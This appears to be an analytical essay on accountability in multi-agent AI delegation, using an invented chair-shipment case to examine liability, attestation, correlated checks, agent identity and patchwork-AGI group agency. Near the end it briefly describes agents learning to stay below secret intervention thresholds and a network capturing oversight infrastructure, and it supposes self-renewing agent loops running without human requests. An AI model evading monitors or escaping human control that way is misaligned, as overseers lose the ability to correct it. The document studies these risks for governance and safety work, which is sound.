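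Suppose the contract places a firebreak at the broker. If the broker accepts liability, the retailer can recover its €18,000 without learning where the code came from. If one lookup in 1,000 leads to such a loss, as assumed earlier, the broker would have to add at least €18 to the price of each booking. If the broker declines liability, its agent could put the A2A task into the "authorization required" state and ask whether it may rely on the data company's code.

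The proposal describes the accepted liability as "non-transitive", meaning that it stops with the agent that accepts it. The proposal doesn't settle whether the broker may recover the money from the data company. The broker should be able to, because otherwise the data company would have little financial reason to correct its table.

Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for actions that are hard to undo, but don't specify how many hops or how much money should trigger one. They suggest using AP2's payment mandates to cap the possible loss. Mandates don't limit storage charges or cancelled orders, so a firebreak would also need a clause covering those.

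### Requests that nobody questions

An agent can stop at a firebreak that a contract has fixed in advance. Noticing an unexpected problem is harder, because a model carries out a wide range of requests without question, known as its zone of indifference. The retailer's request changed from "400 chairs" to "chair" before it reached the data company, and each system complied because neither version broke a safety rule.

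*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review, describes how such details get lost. At each hop, an agent may summarize the task or pass on only part of it, so the final action can carry valid credentials but no longer be connected to what the user authorized.

Tomašev and colleagues add an idea from aviation, the authority gradient. A large difference in rank can discourage a junior pilot from speaking up, and a senior pilot may overestimate what the junior knows. Likewise, an AI model that has learned to please may be reluctant to challenge a request, and a capable model may send a weaker one a description with too little detail. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognize when a permitted request is ambiguous, and then to challenge the sender or ask a person. They don't explain how to train or measure this ability.

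*SentinelAgent* (2026) shows how much the training can matter. It describes a system for government agents that checks at every hand-over whether the original intent has been preserved. The language model that compares the texts caught only 1.7% of malicious hand-overs at first, and 88.3% after training on 190 government examples. With two other kinds of check added, the system caught every attack in 516 test scenarios without a false alarm, though the benchmark was the project's own. The error with the chairs was an omission, not an attack, and a program that compared "chair" with "400 chairs" would probably find nothing wrong.

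### Two checks with the same blind spot

Suppose the broker's agent checks the customs code, the retailer's assistant checks it again, and each misses 20% of wrong codes. If the misses are independent, both checks fail on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of wrong codes. If both agents run on the same model and miss the same codes, the second check catches nothing new and 20% get through.

Most real cases would fall between these figures. If each check misses a share p of the errors and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the share that both miss is

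p² + ρp(1 − p).

| Correlation (ρ) | Wrong codes that pass both checks |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 20% |

A second check that was good at catching exactly what the first one missed would do better than 4%. A customs clerk who looks at the chairs might come close to being such a check.

A shared model is only one source of correlation. The two agents might also consult the same table or lack the same fact. If neither knows that the frames are steel, both could approve a code for wooden chairs even if they run on models from different vendors. In this case the missing fact probably matters more than the choice of model.

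The attestation chain may not even provide two checks on the code. If the retailer verifies the broker's signature and certificate but never checks the code itself, 20% of wrong codes get through no matter how many companies sign.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that over-reliance on a few models or on similar safety training, which they call "cognitive monoculture", could make failures spread from agent to agent. They also want delegators to avoid relying on too narrow a set of agents. But they don't estimate how far models' errors overlap, and A2A doesn't show the retailer which model the broker uses. Their attestations would be more useful if each named the checker's model and sources.

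### Work that is expensive to check

The authors' main answer to uncheckable work is to avoid delegating it. Under what they call contract-first decomposition, an agent may hand over a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If not, the agent splits the task into smaller parts until each one can be checked. This suits computer code, which has tests. A customs code is harder, as their four ways of checking show:

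| Way of checking | Applied to the chairs | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The delegator inspects the result | The retailer's clerk compares the code with the chairs | The clerk must know customs rules |
| A trusted third party inspects it | A customs consultant reviews the code | The review may cost far more than the lookup |
| A cryptographic proof | The data company proves that its program ran correctly | The program may have read a wrong row correctly |
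| Several agents vote and the majority earns a reward | Five agents classify a "chair" | All five may make the same mistake |

The proof in the third row could be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing the data. It would keep the data company's table private but could not show that the table is accurate.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that checking adds overhead. They would let short, predictable and unimportant tasks skip the whole procedure, and sell cheap and high-assurance delegation as separate services. Because competing agents would be tempted to drop expensive checks, they also want checks to be compulsory for some kinds of work, such as financial transactions. But a customs lookup for a few cents would look unimportant by most measures. It matters because a shipment depends on it, and the data company can't see that shipment.

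Checks can also do damage. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) analyses 147 recorded failures on one company's platform, where agents write and repair software. In twelve of them the platform's checks blocked correct work, and the worst used up 107 agent turns without an accepted change. In another, the platform attributed a fault in two components to five, and three agents that had done nothing wrong then broke working code. The team studied its own platform and recorded the failures it found worth writing down, so these figures don't give a failure rate. They suggest that automatic penalties for failed checks could penalise the wrong company.

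### What the broker would have to reveal

The proposal requires the broker to submit the full chain of attestations when it delivers. If the data company signed one of them, the retailer needs to know whose key made the signature, so the broker reveals the supplier it wanted to hide.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted service could issue attestations under pseudonyms, and that cryptographic proofs could hide the underlying data. A firebreak seems simpler, because the retailer has much less reason to ask who the broker's supplier is if the broker accepts full liability and can pay. Tomašev and colleagues also want an unalterable record of who delegated what to whom, but don't specify who may read it.

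### Companies that cannot pay

A company with no money can't honor a promise to accept full liability. The proposal therefore requires the agent's side to deposit a bond with a neutral system before starting work. If the delegator objects within an agreed period, it must deposit a matching bond. A panel of people or AI agents decides the dispute if the programs can't, and the loser may forfeit money.

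In the proposal's sample bid, an agent offers to do a job for $5.00 and post a $0.50 bond. The same 10% on a €5,600 freight booking would be €560, about 3% of the retailer's €18,000 loss. The sample only illustrates a data format, but a bond large enough to cover such a loss would be a burden. A broker with 50 bookings under way would have to lock up €900,000.

Timing is another problem. Customs officers held the chairs some days after the broker's agent had finished its work. If the period for objections had ended by then, the broker would have its bond back, and under the proposal only its reputation score would fall. That would do little to deter a company that can start again under a new name. Insurance might work better, since an insurer can pool many brokers' risks.

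Money is also only one remedy. Cranefield and Oren list others, including correcting the error and guaranteeing that it won't recur. A payment from the broker's bond wouldn't fix the wrong row in the data company's table, and that row could hold up the next importer's chairs.

### The cost of asking a person

The second option at a firebreak is to ask a human, who may end up in a moral crumple zone, serving mainly to absorb blame. Tomašev and colleagues warn against this and against alarm fatigue, in which people who get too many requests approve them without looking. They propose letting routine steps pass and requiring a written justification or manual action only when uncertainty or the stakes are high.

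That is sensible, but it relies on the agent to recognize uncertainty, and the wrong code looked just like a right one. If the broker asked about every lookup, the buyer would see about 1,000 requests for each one that led to a large loss.

Whom the agent asks matters more than how often it asks. With an average loss of €18 per lookup, asking a customs clerk who catches half of the wrong codes is worth up to €9. Asking a buyer who catches one in twenty is worth 90 cents, probably less than the time she needs to read the question. Neither figure includes the cost of delaying the lorry.

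A careless approval could make the buyer's position worse. Blycha and colleagues designed a legal architecture that records each approval against the person who gave it, even if that person never evaluated the request. They compare this to the way the law treats any signature, and acknowledge that their design doesn't prevent people from approving requests without evaluating them. A fair firebreak would therefore have to show the buyer the code, its source and the assumed frame material. If the broker can't supply these, she doesn't have the information to make a decision, and the liability should stay with the broker.

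Tomašev and colleagues also point out that people who rarely do a job lose the ability to judge it. They suggest that agents give humans some tasks to maintain people's skills. The retailer could have its clerk classify a few shipments by hand, which would also provide an independent check on the broker.

### What MCP and A2A would need

Tomašev and colleagues say MCP makes tool calls easy to log, but object that it gives a caller all of a tool or none of it, shows results without the reasoning behind them, and has no rules on liability or reputation. The first objection is slightly overstated for the July 2026 revision, which lets a server show different tools to callers with different permissions.

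The proposal describes A2A as a protocol for coordination that doesn't protect against dishonest partners. A client that receives the status "completed" gets no proof that the work was done, and the two sides have no structured way to negotiate scope, price and liability beforehand. This is consistent with the gaps found earlier in A2A's audit records.

Their description of the Agent Card is wrong for version 1.0 of A2A. They write that the card lists an agent's "capabilities, pricing, and verifiers", and expect delegators to collect cards to see what the market offers. Google Cloud's published field list has no field for prices or verifiers, and its capabilities field covers only technical options such as streaming. The paper predates the final text of version 1.0, which Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, dates to 12 March 2026. But he mentions no such fields among the changes from older cards,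 so the description was probably never accurate. The paper's examples of status updates, "task blocked" and "resource warning", are not among A2A's task states.

Because these fields are missing, an assistant can't compare brokers' prices or verification methods from their cards. But two companies could already attach a signed attestation to a result through an A2A extension if they first agreed on its format.

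Tomašev and colleagues suggest adding a verification policy to the A2A task. It would list the evidence that must come with the result, such as a test log or a proof, and name the program that checks it. An agent that couldn't provide that evidence would have to decline the job. The retailer could require a signed statement giving the source of the customs code and the material it assumes. Writing the policy would also require someone at the retailer to think about the frames before the chairs left Gdańsk, which might help more than the signed statement.

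### Shared identifiers instead of a chain of vouching

Governments or industry bodies could build shared infrastructure that identifies agents and their operators, so that the chain doesn't rely on each company to vouch for the next. Kolt (2026) argues in a law review article that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling someone who acts for you, may fail with agents that work very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support visibility and liability.

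If every agent and tool server had a registered identifier, and each result carried the identifiers of all contributors, the retailer could find the data company without the broker's help. The attestation chain lacks this advantage because it breaks wherever one company refuses to sign or goes out of business. But identifiers don't make anyone check the code, and the broker could still leave out the data company's identifier.

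*AI Identity* (2026) finds that current identity schemes also work poorly for long chains. "Know your agent" schemes assess an agent much as a bank checks a new customer, but they can't limit what a second agent does after the first has delegated to it. By the third or fourth hop, an agent can cause harm that nobody can trace to a responsible person. The paper proposes proof of origin at every hop. A registry would still be needed to tell the retailer which company signed, while the chain of signatures would show what that company did.

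### Working versions since February 2026

Several projects have built tokens or records for longer chains, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* compared them in September 2026. The projects broadly agree on keeping the whole chain, narrowing rights at each hop, tying authority to one task and leaving evidence for an audit. The review describes this as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

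*AIP* reports that its tokens grow by 340 to 380 bytes per hand-over and that its software rejected all 600 attacks in its tests. In a trial with real model calls, the tokens accounted for less than 0.1% of the total running time. The tokens mainly control what an agent may do.

Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, come closer to the attestation chain. Their design helps an investigator establish which operator released an output and whether the company named as its client delegated the work. The operator's software, not the agent, signs a hash of each output. When one company hands work to another, both must sign the record that links them.

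They compared the two-signature design with two others in which only the company receiving the work signs the link. Someone who steals that company's key can invent a client under either of those designs. The two-signature design rejects the false claim because the supposed client never signed. An attacker with both keys, or two companies that collude, can defeat all three.

In one test, an agent found another's Agent Card, sent it a job through A2A and received text that a language model had written after an MCP tool call. All 30 tasks with double signatures passed verification and took 813 milliseconds on average, compared with 771 without evidence. The simpler single-signature version took 826, so with only 30 tasks per design, ordinary variation was probably larger than the difference between the designs. Signing takes little computing time, but the client's signing service must be online,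 and the hand-over fails if it doesn't respond.

Liu and Yu ran this test as separate programs on one computer, so no independent companies had to trust each other's keys. They assume that somebody controls which operators can join the list of trusted keys, and they don't claim protection in an open network where anyone can register. The two agents' operators signed the records but the tool server did not, so a wrong customs code would have entered the second agent's answer without a signature from the company that supplied it.

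## Could a composition that nobody designed be an agent?

No one decided that the retailer's assistant, the broker's agent and the data company's server should work together on the chairs. They did one job, and then the combination ended. If such a combination lasted, it might start to behave like an agent itself, with aims that none of the companies gave it.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) gave reasons to expect advanced AI to be a growing stock of services, each with a bounded task, rather than the one powerful agent with its own goals that writers had mostly imagined. A translation service, for example, turns one text into another and then stops. Together, the services could do anything people need, including developing new services. In his account, people choose the goals and combine the services deliberately, much as engineers would build a self-driving car that talks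 to its passengers from separate parts for vision, planning and speech.

He expected the parts to stay narrow, because abilities that a task doesn't need cost money. Vehicles are specialized in a similar way, with buses built to carry many passengers and racing cars built for speed.

Drexler also explained why a set of services wouldn't normally add up to one agent. The services can work against each other, as when one proposes a plan and another looks for faults in it, and no standard method combines their separate aims into one. A client can also use one service without the other. The retailer could ask a second broker to check the first broker's customs code, which would be pointless if the two brokers were one entity.

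He still called unintended agent-like behavior "a real concern", because evolution had produced powerful agents out of much simpler ones. He thought harmful interactions among services would probably be routine, so researchers would know them from experience and wouldn't suddenly face one dangerous agent.

### General ability spread over many agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gave the possibility more weight. Three of its five authors later wrote the delegation framework discussed in the last section. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety methods assume that one developer will build AGI as a single system and can test it before release. Tomašev and colleagues argue that general ability may appear first in a network of narrower agents, which they call a patchwork AGI.

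In one example, an agent has to produce a financial analysis. It asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the revenue figures and a fourth to analyze the trend using code, then writes the summary itself. None of the four could have done the whole job alone.

From here one can build an argument that such a network is an agent:

1. The skills that general ability requires can be spread over agents from many developers.
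2. Protocols and run-time routing can join those agents without a central designer.
3. The joined whole can pursue ends in a lasting way.

If all three premises are true, somebody should assess the whole as an agent in its own right, as well as its parts. Tomašev and colleagues argue directly for the first two. They come close to the third when they compare such networks to corporations, which may have aims different from their members' aims.

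The first premise rests on AI skills being uneven and on cost, since a business will often prefer a cheap specialist to an expensive model that can do everything. Part of this evidence is out of date. The 2025 paper noted that most models could not reliably handle software tasks that take a person three hours. METR, a research organization that measures this, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete half of the tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, about as far as its tests can measure. If single models keep improving like this, one of them may reach general ability before any network does. Specialists could still be cheaper, but then the network would save money and add little ability.

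On the second premise, Tomašev and colleagues describe MCP and A2A as the infrastructure that lets skills be "discovered, routed, and aggregated". General ability might build up gradually, or arrive suddenly when somebody introduces better software for dividing up work. They consider it "not inconceivable" that no central orchestrator would be needed, because agents could borrow or buy skills from each other. The open-registry version of the chairs case shows how a single link can form without a designer, but not whether thousands of such links would add up to anything coherent. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, models rarely delegated when nobody told them to.

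Neither premise is about aims. Tomašev and colleagues would recognize a patchwork AGI by its results, when a network routinely solves a broad range of tasks that no member can solve alone. A stock market similarly sets a price that no trader could have calculated, but few people would call it an agent. Tomašev and colleagues themselves write at one point that AGI of this kind is "not an entity" and describe it as a state of affairs. So the argument depends on the third premise.

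### Beliefs, goals and the capacity to act

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit worked out what makes a group an agent. They had companies, churches, universities and governments in mind. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they treat three conditions as each necessary for agency and together sufficient.

An agent has states that represent how things are, which work like beliefs, and states that specify how things should be, which work like goals. It can use both to intervene when the world doesn't match its goals. None of this requires consciousness or a brain. *Instrumental Robots* argues that even AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, probably qualifies as an agent, since it represents the position on the board and picks moves that lead to a win.

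The retailer's assistant could therefore be an agent on these terms, and so could the broker's. That leaves open whether the two of them and the data company's server together make up a further agent. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, warns that cooperation isn't enough. Workers on strike act together and produce a joint effect, but each worker remains the one who acts. A company is different because observers can't make good sense of its behavior without treating the company itself as having beliefs and goals. List regards this as evidence that a group satisfies the three conditions, not as the definition of an agent.

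The chairs composition has something like beliefs, but they are spread across its parts. The assistant had the price limit, the broker's agent had the booking and the data company had the code, and no procedure combined them. The goal of getting the chairs to Lyon was the retailer's. The composition is not an agent because it fails the third condition. When customs officers held the shipment, the world no longer matched the goal, and an agent would have responded. The A2A task had already ended as "completed", and nothing in the composition responded, so people at the retailer had to deal with the delay.

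### A network that renews its own tasks

A second invented example is harder. The retailer tells its purchasing assistant to keep the Lyon warehouse stocked and sets no end date. A chair factory's supply agent must keep the production line busy, and the broker's agent must keep its lorries full. The assistant orders chairs, and the supply agent schedules a batch and reserves transport for it. The broker's agent then offers the retailer a discount on space in the next lorry, and the assistant orders enough chairs to fill it. Each finished task starts another, so the orders have continued since spring without any person requesting chairs.

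| Condition | The single shipment | The standing network |
|---|---|---|
| Something like beliefs | Separate records that nobody combines | Separate records that keep influencing each other |
| Something like goals | The retailer's goal, for one job | Each operator's goal, and perhaps a common tendency to keep ordering |
| Acting when the world doesn't match | None after the task ends | The agents replace a missing partner and resume orders |

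The network outlasts the shipment, but Zhu and Cai distinguish the survival of an objective from the survival of memory, credentials and obligations. The order history might last for years while the assistant's permission to spend expires on Friday. If the network stopped when that permission expired, it would have been running on the retailer's authority and unable to persist on its own.

One could test whether the network has a goal of its own by changing one company's setting. Suppose the retailer halves its stock target. If orders fall by half, the retailer's goal is enough to explain them. But if discounts and new batches push orders back to the old level, and this happens again whenever any of the companies changes its settings, the goal "keep the chairs moving" might predict events better than the three companies' separate instructions.

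Even that result could have a simpler explanation. *Groups as fictional agents* applies the parsimony principle that we should attribute no more intelligence to a system than we need to understand its behavior. With three agents, an observer who knows each one's instructions can probably predict the orders without mentioning the network. A network of 10,000 agents might be too complicated for that, but difficulty in explaining a system from its parts doesn't prove that it has goals. A traffic jam can continue after all the original cars have left, and it has no goals.

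Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that an AI system needs some unity of purpose to count as an agent. The standing network seems to lack this, since the factory wants a high price for its chairs and the retailer wants a low one. List would not reject the network as an agent for that reason alone, because the members of a company also disagree. But a company has ways of settling disagreements so that its members then act on the result, while the network has only a price.

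The network comes closer to being an agent on a rival account. According to *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, a group agent consists of processes that actively produce and sustain it, and it declines if any of them stops. The ordering, production and transport in the standing network sustain each other in roughly this way. But two simple programs that place an order with each other every morning would also sustain each other, without anything resembling a belief. The account therefore seems to describe what keeps a group going better than what makes it an agent.

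#### A decision that no member would make

The network could come to hold a view of its own in one way. List cites formal results showing that a group's judgment on a question need not follow its members' judgments, and that in extreme cases no member shares the group's judgment. Suppose the three agents should order an extra batch only if stocks are low, the price is fair and the lorries can deliver in time, and each operator has told its agent to accept whatever most of the three report on each point.

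| | Stocks low? | Price fair? | Delivery in time? | Would order on its own view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing assistant | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Supply agent | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Broker's agent | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The batch goes ahead |

Each of the three agents would refuse the batch, yet together they order it. If an investigator asked each company whether its agent had wanted the batch, all three would truthfully say no.

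This is probably the best case for treating a network as more than its members. But it depends on a shared rule for forming a joint view, and companies have such rules because people wrote them. If three companies adopted the same voting rule for their agents, they would have designed much of the network. The features that would make a network most like an agent are the least likely to appear by accident. Drexler's point about evolution is the main reason to doubt this, since networks that happen to renew themselves will outlast those that don't.

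#### Harm without an agent

A network can do harm even if it has no goals. Suppose each of the three agents adds a 10% safety margin to the quantity it passes on. After one trip round the loop, an order for 400 chairs has grown to 400 × 1.1³ ≈ 532. After three trips it is 400 × 1.1⁹ ≈ 943. Each company sees the requested quantity grow by about a third on every trip and could mistake this for rising demand. The growth continues until the retailer runs out of money or floor space.

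The argument is right that somebody should assess the whole network, but the reason is that its parts can interact badly. Assessors can do this without first deciding whether the network is an agent.

### Does somebody always stand behind the task?

One objection is that each task in the network comes from a principal. The retailer told its assistant to keep the warehouse stocked, and the other two companies gave instructions as well. If a person or company is behind every action, there seems to be no need to assume there is a further agent.

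List replies that causing something to exist doesn't make its actions one's own. Parents help make their children who they are, but people don't normally hold them responsible for what their children do as adults. He holds people responsible for a group's or a machine's action only if they knowingly carried it out, authorized it or designed the system. In the standing network, no person carries out the orders, each company has authorized only its own agent, and nobody designed the loop. The companies together may therefore bear too little responsibility to account for the harm, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

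Pettit's example of such a gap is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. Pettit's remedy was to hold the company itself responsible, which a court can do by taking its assets or licence. Tomašev and colleagues likewise point to corporate law as a model for groups of agents. The standing network has no assets, licence or address, so someone would first have to register it and put money into it.

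The objection therefore doesn't show that no group agent could exist, since people are also behind everything a company does. It is stronger as an argument about who is to blame. List himself doubts that unpredictability alone excuses the makers and operators of a machine. A retailer that lets software place orders with no end date and no limit has made a careless choice, and it can't escape responsibility by blaming the network, just as Air Canada couldn't by blaming its chatbot.

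Having a person in the network doesn't mean a person is in charge either. Tomašev and colleagues describe a network that hires human experts for narrow jobs but sets the objectives itself. If the assistant paid a customs clerk to classify one chair, the clerk would be working for the network without directing it.

### Will the networks stay small?

Another objection is that today's network of agents is so sparse that it is unlikely to develop a loop that no one notices, let alone general intelligence. Xiong and colleagues say that fragmented interfaces, weak governance and brittle coordination between agents constrain existing deployments. More than 150 organizations back A2A, but researchers found only 310 valid Agent Cards on the public web.

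Tomašev and colleagues largely accept this. They expect that as long as putting agents to work is expensive, the network will stay sparse and the risk will come later. They compare agents to electricity and information technology, where companies spent years reorganizing before productivity rose. They worry that common standards could bring the cost of connecting agents close to zero, and that use might then grow faster than anyone can build the safeguards.

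Standards remove only part of the work, however. The broker and the retailer would still need an account, a contract and some way to check a customs code. This work would shrink quickly only if companies stopped checking, and competition might push them to do that. Growth from skipped checks would be more dangerous than growth from better software, because the companies would have removed the points where a person might notice a loop.

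### Who would run the safeguards?

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection so that one layer may catch what another misses. They name some of the parties that would run these layers and leave others implicit.

| Layer | Examples | Who would have to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | A closed marketplace with guarded gateways, a record that nobody can alter, automatic pauses | The operator of the marketplace |
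| Safety of each agent | Certified resistance to attacks, a reliable way to stop the agent | Developers, operators and whoever issues the certificates |
| Monitoring | Trained human overseers who can intervene, software that maps the links between agents | Independent bodies with access to every company's traffic |
| Outside rules | Liability law, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international agreements | Governments, courts, insurers and licensed auditors |

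The first layer assumes agents trade inside a controlled environment, separate from the open internet. Every agent would need an identity tied to a verified legal owner before it could enter. An automatic circuit breaker would slow or stop trading if, for example, transactions between agents suddenly multiplied. Small taxes on each interaction would discourage agents from flooding each other with messages.

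A2A, by contrast, lets any company publish an Agent Card on its own website, with no operator to admit, tax or suspend it. Cloud companies that run agents for customers could enforce some of these rules on their own platforms, but a broker could host its agent elsewhere. Someone would have to persuade companies to trade inside the marketplace, and Tomašev and colleagues note that safer agents may lose business to cheaper, less careful ones. They suggest safety certificates that let an agent charge more, but acknowledge that this is hard to get right.

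Stopping a network of agents is harder than stopping a single agent. The overseer would have to track every task that one agent has handed to another, and A2A doesn't guarantee that a remote agent will cancel a task when asked.

Monitoring has a similar problem. Tomašev and colleagues want software to look for clusters of agents that are "solidifying into an intelligence core", and want investigators to have logs of prompts and tool calls, but opaque execution is meant to keep those records private. They also argue that a multi-agent system may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers would regulate visible transactions instead of hidden reasoning. That is true only if an overseer can see the transactions, and in the standing network each company sees only its own.

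Looking at companies in pairs wouldn't be enough. An overseer who watched only the retailer and the factory might mistake the growing orders between them for rising demand. Only someone who followed the quantity all the way round would see that the companies' own safety margins were causing the growth. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which takes up the patchwork hypothesis, proposes a governance system with this limitation, since it monitors single agents and pairs of agents but doesn't analyze the network as a whole.

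An overseer with that much access would be powerful. Tomašev and colleagues warn that human interests, or the network itself, might capture the central infrastructure and switch off the protections or turn them to other uses. They acknowledge that many of the measures still need development. They would have overseers keep the thresholds for intervention secret, since agents might learn to stay just below them. But secrecy would make it harder for companies to challenge an overseer that stopped their trade.

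The three companies could break this particular loop without a new institution. If the retailer's instruction expired every 90 days and only a person could renew it, someone would have to look at the number of chairs in Lyon.
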